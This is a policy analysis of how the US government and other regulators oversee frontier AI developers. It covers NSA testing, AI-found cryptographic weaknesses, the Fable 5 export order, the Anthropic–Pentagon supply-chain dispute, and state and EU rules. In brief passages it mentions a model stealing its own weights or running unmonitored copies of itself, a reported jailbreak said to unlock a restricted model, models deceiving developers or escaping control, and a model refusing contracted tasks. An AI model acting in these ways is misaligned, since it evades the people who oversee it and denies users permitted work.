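Security agencies can also help developers protect their models' weights from thieves, who could use a stolen model without its safeguards. CSET considers leading American models vulnerable to theft by the Chinese government. It expects that even creating the option to protect some of them against a state could take years, because these models must stay available to huge numbers of unvetted users.

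The agencies can warn companies about attacks and share what they have learned from running secure facilities. They can't always explain a warning, since doing so might expose a spy or a tapped phone. Companies also have useful information. Microsoft, for example, works with OpenAI to monitor attackers' activity.

Three days after signing the executive order, Trump issued NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI for national security. It directs the secretaries of defence and energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to help the industry secure its data centres and advanced AI technology. The Congressional Research Service says this help could include information sharing, joint testing and technical support. The memo also calls for closer partnerships with AI companies, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

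There is little public evidence of results. On 30 November Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, were still urging Washington to treat the security of frontier developers as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision. The economic argument for this is strong. Much of the harm from a theft would fall on people other than the company's shareholders, so the state has a reason to pay for some of the protection or to insist on it.

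Testing can work against this aim if it puts extra copies of the weights on government computers. The order requires government access to come with protections against leaks, hackers and disloyal insiders.

A model might also steal its own weights. The October practices single out the ways an agent could copy its weights or run unmonitored copies of itself. Strict limits on outgoing data would help against both spies and agents.

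### Does the benchmark need to be secret?

The case for secrecy is strongest for a test's questions, because developers could train on published ones and some of the solutions would teach attackers new methods. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the order but accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. However, a test can be private without being a state secret, as Scale AI's DualChem is.

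It is harder to decide whether the pass mark should be secret. If developers knew it, they could adjust a model to score just below it and avoid the label. But while it stays secret, outsiders can't tell whether the NSA applies it consistently. Hickok points out that security staff at companies running essential services may not know it either, although they have to defend against these models.

Results may need to stay secret for a while, for example until a software maker has fixed the flaws that a model found. CSET accepts some temporary ambiguity about what the best models can do so that officials have time to respond, but warns that too much secrecy could cause mistrust between countries. AISI publishes detailed scores without revealing its test networks, so it is hard to justify keeping every result secret permanently.

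The government has very little reason to hide the procedure, because foreign hackers would gain almost nothing from knowing how a company applies, how long the NSA takes or whether anyone can appeal. Semafor's commentator notes that governments don't use secret methods to approve drugs or test cars. He doubts that the White House is hiding much, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. He thinks the real use of the process is to give the government a head start on new cyber abilities, for both attack and defence.

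That head start leads to the most serious objection, which is that the NSA tests models it also wants to use. NSPM-11 requires agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff. Developers are expected to provide covered models early, so the NSA can see more models sooner if it sets a lower threshold for coverage. It may also have reasons not to disclose a flaw that helps it spy. This doesn't prove that the NSA would rig a test, but outsiders have no way to check.

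Outsiders also can't find honest mistakes in unpublished tests. AISI discovered faulty instructions in its July tests and a configuration error in Zero Energy, and it published both, so readers could take them into account. NSA engineers will presumably make similar errors. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no one outside to validate its work.

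The benchmark covers only cyber ability. A model that could help someone make a dangerous biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify, so the order's request for early access would not apply to it. Other agencies may still test it, but they would have to negotiate their own arrangements.

### Who could check the NSA's work?

The Federation's main proposal is to have outsiders with security clearances assess the tests. The Pentagon would appoint federally funded research centres to do this, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings and experience in cybersecurity, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Officials would still make the final decision.

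But the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, already pays these centres under contract, so they may hesitate to embarrass an important customer. An extra review would also use up some of the 30 days. It would make more sense for the centres to examine the benchmark before a model arrives and later recheck a sample of the NSA's decisions. Six companies agreed under the Accord to hire external auditors by the end of December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), but those auditors could not do this job without security clearances and the NSA's permission.

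Congress can see classified material, but the order doesn't require the NSA to send it an unclassified summary. Hickok notes that the order also gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. Congress is likely to apply closer scrutiny from January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the industry's ties to the White House. A confidential annual report would help them only if they also had staff with security clearances who understood the tests.

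The government could also publish a short summary every few months. It might give the number of models tested and designated, the types of ability covered, the average testing time, and the number of serious problems that developers had fixed. None of this would reveal any test questions. The agencies have already shown that they can write such a document. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that on 2 December they announced that AI discoveries affected some encryption but posed no immediate and widespread threat, without naming the systems. Readers still have to trust that conclusion, so a summary would be much more useful if a cleared auditor had checked it.

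Publishing the procedure should come first, because it would cost almost nothing and would put small developers on a more equal footing with OpenAI and Anthropic.

### GCHQ advises while AISI tests

Like the NSA, GCHQ both spies on foreign communications and protects its own country's networks, the latter through the NCSC. Britain therefore has the same conflict of interest inside one agency, but GCHQ only supports public testing, for example by helping to review the design of Zero Energy. AISI, a civilian body, runs the tests and publishes the scores. In the United States, the NSA's director decides which models count, and NIST is only one of the bodies that officials consult.

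Civilian testers can get close access without an intelligence agency in charge. Anthropic gave red teams from both AISI and its American counterpart direct access to its classifiers' scores and was in touch with them daily at critical times, according to *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

The British arrangement suits questions that officials can discuss in public. It is less suitable for tests built on secret flaws or weapons data, because AISI could publish little about them and only its cleared staff could work on them. GCHQ may run secret tests of its own, so AISI's reports don't necessarily contain everything the British state knows. AISI also depends on American companies' freedom to share their models with a foreign government. Conner's open questions include whether the unpublished American framework limits that freedom.

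## Who decides when an AI discovery is both a public danger and an intelligence asset?

In autumn 2026 AI companies told the US government about weaknesses in encryption in current use. The NSA both breaks codes and protects them, so it had reasons both to warn the public and to keep quiet. By early December it had issued a warning without naming the weaknesses, and newspapers reported that it had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research.

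### How a spy can read today's messages later

Encryption does two jobs on the internet, as Hindustan Times' *AI didn't crack encryption that protects the internet* explains. It lets a phone and a website agree on a secret key over an open network, so that only they can unscramble what they send each other. It also supports digital signatures, which prove that a message or a piece of software comes from its claimed source. Both jobs mostly rely on mathematical problems that are easy in one direction and very hard in the other. In RSA, one of the most widely used methods, a computer can multiply two huge prime numbers instantly but has no practical way to recover them from the product. A large enough quantum computer could recover them, but nobody has built one yet.

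Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on mathematical problems that should be hard even for quantum computers. In August 2024 NIST approved two important post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both use lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions, and need more data than the methods they replace. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) reports that agreeing a key takes 2,272 bytes with ML-KEM, against 64 bytes with a modern pre-quantum method.

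A spy who taps a cable can store an encrypted message along with the exchange that set up its key. If somebody later solves the mathematical problem protecting that key, the spy can work out the key and read the message. Switching to stronger encryption in 2030 would not protect a message recorded in 2026. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later", and the NSA says adversaries are already collecting data for it.

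The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a rule for when to switch to new encryption. The switch is already late if the years the data must stay secret plus the years the switch will take exceed the years until someone can break the present encryption. A hospital that must protect records for 20 years and needs four years to change its systems therefore needs its present encryption to last 24 years. AI makes it harder to predict when that encryption will be broken, because a model might find a mathematical shortcut that needs no quantum computer.

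### From rumour to official warning

Anthropic had already published some code-breaking results. In July, Claude Mythos Preview improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature method, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that in September an Anthropic engineer used Claude to help break an 896-bit RSA challenge, which took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips. Ordinary RSA keys have 2,048 bits and are vastly harder to break.

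On 16 November Anthropic privately shared new findings with several cryptographers, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. Anthropic also gave drafts to the US government. Rumours then spread that a frontier developer had broken 2,048-bit RSA, and Elon Musk said he had heard this from a few people. The companies stayed silent. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's NCSC, called the situation "a clown show", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026).

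The four papers that Anthropic published on 30 November had nothing to do with RSA. One described a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It is "asymptotically" faster than earlier methods, which means that its running time grows more slowly as keys get longer, but it overtakes them only at key sizes far beyond those in use. At today's sizes it is much slower than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 independent cryptographers, estimated that the attack would need a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long.

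Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in "structured" lattices, the kind both standards use. The other three papers raised Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices, which are slower to use, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

Two official statements followed on 2 December. In the first, the NSA said that frontier companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It called these discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computers, "a significant threat" and urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to post-quantum methods faster. In the second, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

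Late that day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Microsoft and Oracle jointly backed the call to change encryption, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed that his company had been briefed on "something" but said he could not yet give all the details.

### Significant, but not immediate and widespread

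The two official statements are compatible. A discovery could be significant without posing an immediate threat if, for example, it cut a cipher's expected life from 20 years to five. The agencies ruled out only a threat that was both immediate and widespread, so their joint wording also allows for an immediate threat to a few systems. Still, a bank's security manager could easily conclude from the first statement that the bank was in danger and from the second that it was safe.

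The NSA's technical guidance still recommends the lattice-based standards, according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*, which makes Anthropic's published paper a poor explanation for the agency's warning about unnamed weaknesses. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) nevertheless linked the paper to the warning. An unnamed US official told the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery, in a story the Hindustan Times carried as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

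The guidance also accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change. If a company had found a fast way to factor large numbers, lengthening keys from 2,048 to 3,072 bits would add little protection. The NSA's acceptance of the longer keys is therefore evidence against the worst rumour, provided its advice is honest.

### What the reported pause rests on

On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to keep any further work within a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, writes that the newspaper cited people familiar with the matter and that the NSA had made the request weeks earlier, before the rumours about RSA. The Financial Times reported the same request and said unpublished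 breakthroughs at both companies had prompted the public warning.

The NSA has spent months testing cryptographic standards with AI and keeps the results secret, according to New York Times reporting cited in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026). OpenAI had reportedly already sealed off its own work. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's models to attack encryption because a breakthrough could "melt the internet", according to a report by The Information cited in The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*.

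| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| AI companies disclosed discoveries that affect some encryption in use | The NSA, publicly |
| The threat is not immediate and widespread | The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, publicly |
| The discovery is new and valid | Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's technical chief, by name |
| It differs from what Anthropic published | An unnamed US official and the Financial Times |
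| The NSA asked for a pause | Unnamed people; neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied it by 4 December |
| A company has broken 2,048-bit RSA | Rumours on social media; nobody has shown evidence |

Whitehouse's comment is the best public evidence that the discovery is real, but it doesn't confirm who made the discovery or what the NSA asked for. HeadTopics' *KI-Forschung an Kryptografie* relays the comment from the Financial Times.

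### Protection or advantage?

If the reports are correct, the NSA may have wanted to protect the public. Every researcher who knows how to break a common cipher is a target for foreign spies, and a small team is easier to guard. Very few organisations are ready for a published attack. The security company Artemis says 95 percent of the certificates it sees at its customers still use 2,048-bit RSA and none are post-quantum (gHale, 2026, *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

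The same request would suit an agency that wanted to read foreign messages. The agency would see each new attack early, and fewer outsiders could tell its targets what to fix.

The NSA's public warning supports the protective explanation, because foreign governments can follow the advice too. But the agency loses less intelligence from the warning than it seems to. A foreign ministry that changes its encryption in 2027 cannot protect the messages it sent in 2026, and the NSA may have recorded some of them.

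A pause also slows defensive research. The review group wants AI companies to work with the wider cryptography community and NIST to standardise more methods based on different kinds of mathematics, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. Someone has to try to break those methods before banks rely on them, and AI models may be among the best tools for doing so.

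A pause is also unlikely to last as long as the repair. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that the most important federal systems must replace their key-agreement methods by the end of 2030 and their digital signatures by the end of 2031, while most others have until 2035. If, hypothetically, five other groups each had a 10 percent chance per year of independently finding the same weakness, the chance that at least one would find it would be 41 percent in the first year and 88 percent over four years. Even a modest annual chance of rediscovery adds up over the time a migration takes.

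### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The United States already has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for spying. The White House published the charter of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process in November 2017. "Equities" here means the competing interests of different parts of government. The process has four main steps:

1. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs.
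2. Other agencies have five business days to say whether they have an interest in it.
3. If they disagree about what to do, they discuss it, and then a board decides. The board includes the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce, State and the Treasury, as well as the CIA.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, officials tell the product's maker, normally within seven business days. If it chooses to keep the flaw, it reconsiders the decision every year.

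The board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attack could do, whether adversaries are likely to find the flaw and whether users would install a fix. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence, police work and military operations. It also considers the harm to American companies and foreign relations if people learned that the government had known about the flaw.

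Keeping a software flaw secret can end up harming the public. For years the NSA exploited a weakness in Microsoft Windows with a tool called EternalBlue, until someone stole the tool. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack used it to spread around the world and disrupted British hospitals.

The public learns little about the board's choices. In its first official count, released in early 2025, the government reported that it had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023 but did not say how many it had kept secret.

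### A poor fit for a company's discovery

The process governs what agencies do with their knowledge, so it gives them no authority over a company that wants to publish its own discovery. Anthropic shared its lattice papers with the government and then released them. If a company discloses a discovery to the NSA in confidence, however, under the charter agreements with private partners can limit what officials may pass on. The terms on which a company shares a discovery could therefore determine, before the board meets, whether officials may disclose it.

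The procedure also works best for a flaw in one product with one maker. Microsoft can send a repair for Windows to millions of computers, but thousands of organisations have to replace RSA in their own systems, and some devices have built-in software that cannot be changed. Even after they replace it, a spy can still read messages recorded earlier. Disclosing the flaw without giving them time to prepare could therefore do more harm than disclosing an ordinary software flaw, but keeping it secret leaves people sending messages that a spy can store.

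An annual review is too slow if several AI companies could find the same weakness within months. The NSA also has a large role, because the charter makes it responsible for running the secretariat and for submitting flaws in cryptography that it has certified or approved.

Despite these faults, a board with civilian departments on it is better than a private arrangement between the NSA and two companies. There is no public evidence that the board considered the autumn discoveries. The company currently decides whom to tell first, and the NSA strongly influences what everyone else hears. Two Democrats in the House of Representatives asked for a classified briefing on 30 November, but a briefing would not give Congress a vote on disclosure.

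A better process would let a civilian official lead the review of any AI discovery that affects a public standard. NIST's cryptographers and a few outside experts with security clearances would take part. The group would set a disclosure date at its first meeting and would have to explain any extension. Companies could still refuse to cooperate, but they would no longer have to choose between publishing an attack and relying on a spy agency's judgement.

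### The secret that strengthened a cipher

In the 1970s the NSA kept a method of attack secret while IBM strengthened a public cipher against it. The cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. IBM's designers discovered the attack, now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages with a chosen difference between them, studies how that difference passes through the cipher, and uses the patterns to work out the key.

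IBM chose the cipher's internal tables to resist this attack. After discussions with the NSA, it kept the reasons secret, and critics suspected that the agency had hidden a weakness in the tables. In 1990 two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published the method and found that DES was surprisingly resistant. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, confirmed in 1994 that his team had known about the attack since 1974. He explained that publishing it would have weakened the American advantage in cryptography.

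The DES case shows that an agency can keep an attack secret and still protect the public if the designers repair the cipher. But IBM repaired DES before anyone relied on it, while the weaknesses of 2026 affect systems already in use. Secrecy also hurt people outside the arrangement. Japanese engineers who didn't know about the attack published a cipher called FEAL in 1987 that proved badly vulnerable.

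The NSA's help with DES had limits, too. The agency persuaded IBM that a 56-bit key was long enough, against the advice of outside critics. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days by trying possible keys one after another.

### The standard that cost the NSA trust

Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers, is the opposite precedent. Encryption needs random numbers to make keys, and anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys. NIST published the method as part of a standard in 2006, with the NSA's strong support. The method used two fixed points on a mathematical curve, and the standard did not explain how the NSA had chosen them.

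In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the points could know a secret relationship between them and use it to predict the rest of the output from a short stretch. Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse the NSA of doing this. In 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the agency had worked to insert weaknesses into encryption standards. NIST then advised people to stop using the method and later withdrew it. The NSA never publicly confirmed a back door, but in 2015 its former research director said it was regrettable that the agency had continued to support the method after 2007.

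Someone other than its owner may take over a back door. Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, used the method with its own point in some products. In 2015 it announced that intruders had tampered with its code, and researchers found that the intruders had replaced Juniper's point. The change probably let them decrypt customers' private connections.

Dual_EC_DRBG is a good reason to be sceptical when the NSA gives technical advice without explaining it, as it did on 2 December, but not to ignore the advice to adopt post-quantum methods. NIST chose ML-KEM and ML-DSA through an open international competition, and cryptographers with no ties to the NSA also recommend the switch. Organisations can combine an older method with a newer one, so that an attacker has to break both.

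In 2014, after the scandal, an outside panel told NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could assess the NSA's advice itself and reject it when necessary. To assess the 2026 discoveries, those cryptographers would also need to see the evidence behind the warning.

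## What can a government compel a developer to do?

The NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, a request they could decline. The Commerce Department, however, gave Anthropic an order on 12 June 2026, and the company shut off its two most advanced models for all customers worldwide.

The table ranks the main instruments, weakest first, by how far each one reaches into a company's decisions.

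| Instrument | What the government can demand | What a developer risks by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Access, a delay or a smaller release | Goodwill |
| Purchasing power | Contract terms that suit the buyer | The contract, and sometimes work for the government's other suppliers |
| Reporting duty (California, New York) | Published safety plans and incident reports | Fines of up to $1 million in California and $3 million in New York |
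| Defense Production Act (US) | Priority for government orders | Up to $10,000 and a year in prison |
| Export controls (US) | A licence before any foreigner uses the model | Up to $1 million and 20 years in prison |
| Market bans and fines (EU) | Information, tests, changes to a model or its withdrawal | The European market, and up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue |

### Eighteen days without Fable

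Fable 5 is a version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 with extra safeguards that made it suitable for the general public. The order barred access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

An export rule can apply to an office in San Francisco because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement by writing to one company, without first publishing a rule. A company that sells online to hundreds of millions of people doesn't normally know their nationalities, so Anthropic suspended access for Americans too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude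 Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationalities.

The government acted on a report of a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards, that supposedly gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026) identified Amazon as the source of the report. Anthropic said the order contained no details and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the technique was to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and Anthropic said other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

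If Anthropic is right, the order added little security, because an attacker who lost access to Fable could have used OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But this account comes from the company that lost its product, and the risks it then worked on with the government remain undisclosed. Officials also had a reason to act before they were certain. If the jailbreak had unlocked Mythos, the public would have had access to it while officials studied the problem further.

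The Commerce Department issued the order, but officials outside it also weighed in on the decision. Transformer cites a Politico list of seven officials who did so: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, his under secretary for export controls Jeffrey Kessler, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and three White House aides. Chris Fall, then head of CAISI, was not on the list, although he held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday.

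On 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos to some "trusted" American organisations, and on 30 June it withdrew the export controls on both Mythos and Fable. According to a letter from Lutnick quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic had promised in return to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on releases of Mythos, Fable "and future models". The last promise goes well beyond fixing one jailbreak. Lutnick also wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. No American statute requires a developer to get approval for a model, but the export order had given the government a say in Anthropic's later releases.

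### OpenAI waits without an order

In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed and delayed the full launch. Press accounts describe a request with no licence requirement behind it, and attribute it to the White House without naming an official. The stated reason was the model's advanced capabilities, but no test result or threshold was made public. According to Transformer, CAISI was only peripherally involved in the delay and in the later decision to approve the model.

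Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

OpenAI had a good reason to accept the request, which meant some delay, because it had just seen the order take a working product away from customers of its rival Anthropic.

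### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

A buyer that is unhappy with a supplier can usually do no more than take its business elsewhere. In early 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, went much further against Anthropic.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

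On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive defence systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the designation treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while using the Act treated it as essential to national security.

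Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal letter reached the company on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the Pentagon, had emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and written "I think we are very close here."

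### The Defense Production Act

Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, but didn't. The 1950 law lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and fill them before other orders. Another part of it lets the government demand information from industry, and the Biden administration based its abandoned reporting rule for AI developers on that part.

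The government could probably have used the Act to get the Pentagon priority access to Claude, but it is much less clear that it could have used the Act to remove Anthropic's restrictions. The Commerce Department's rules generally let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for an item the supplier doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was a regular term and that a model retrained to refuse less would be a new product. The government could have replied that these exceptions concern matters such as price and payment, and that a restriction written only into a contract can be lifted without retraining the model. Hegseth never invoked the Act, so no court had to choose between these arguments.

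### Two laws and two verdicts

The Pentagon based its designation on two laws, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains.

In California, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything on 27 August. The first law, section 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. But nobody disputed that Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it could no longer trust the company. Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing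 beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from doing any business with the company.

The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Two of three judges found "ample support" for the designation, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design the model to refuse tasks the contract allowed. They accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but considered them irrelevant under the law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals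 court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The two courts were partly concerned with different stages of a model's use. Lin considered what Anthropic could do to a Claude model already in use, while the majority in Washington considered what Anthropic could build into a model before its release. Anthropic replaces old models with newly trained ones, so the next version could refuse tasks that the current one performs. The Pentagon tests each version before using it, and the government never explained why those tests would miss such a change. The tests might miss a rare refusal, but they could miss one in any developer's model, so this is a weak reason to exclude only Anthropic.

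The Pentagon's better argument, which doesn't depend on sabotage, is that in a democracy elected leaders and the law decide how the armed forces use their tools, and a supplier should not be able to overrule them. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had suggested officials call the company in real time for permission to make an exception, which a commander in a battle could hardly do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticised Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty this creates. The appeals court had similar concerns in April, when it refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court did not want judges managing the military's AI purchases during an active conflict.

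Anthropic replies that it knows how its models fail. It told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance law was written before AI could combine so much information about people. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Together, these arguments justify the Pentagon ending the contract, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but they are a poor reason to also penalise the company. Seventeen former national security officials warned the appeals court that developers can't promise safe products if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

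Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had stretched a law meant for hostile foreigners to cover any government contractor, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

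Meanwhile the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. The September ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Contractors can also use Claude in their work for other customers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. Yet it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, about 400 times the maximum value of the Pentagon agreement. Spending alone gives the government little leverage over a company of this size. The greater threat is the government's influence over thousands of contractors, which might stop using Claude altogether to be safe.

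### What California and New York require

State laws require less than the Pentagon did, but their requirements are written down and apply to every large developer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model. Developers have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

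New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The California law also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for models they use internally. This is one of the few binding rules covering the unreleased models that worried AISI's leaders in November. But officials have to rely on the companies' summaries, since they cannot test the models.

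A duty to report incidents also depends heavily on how the law defines an incident. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. So a spy could copy a frontier model without the developer having to report it, even though the victims of later attacks would benefit most from an early warning. Loss of control over a model also counts only if it causes death or injury, unless the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Many of the escapes and break-ins of 2026 would probably fall outside this definition.

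Federal lawmakers have struggled with the same problem. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, but four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology (Khan, 2026).

### What the European Commission can do

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, belongs in this group.

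The Commission's AI Office can proceed in stages:

1. It asks the developer for documents or other information. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, say what information is needed and set a deadline. A developer that sends false or misleading answers can be fined.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or if it suspects a serious risk across the Union, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access through the developer's interface or by other means, including the source code.
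3. It can require the developer to comply with the law, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. The difference matters most when compliance is expensive. If a company expected to earn $20 million by releasing a model a week early, it could treat an American state's fine as a cost of doing business.

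The procedure is slower than the order that stopped Fable in an evening, but it lets the developer respond and leaves a written record for a court. The Act applies to models placed on the European market, so its main gap is that it gives regulators much less power over a model that never goes on sale, such as one an American company keeps for its own engineers.

### A compulsory test that cannot stop a release

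On 2 June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law that would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. This would end reliance on voluntary agreements and the 30-day access scheme. However, CAISI could not block a release, and a company could release its model if CAISI missed the evaluation deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

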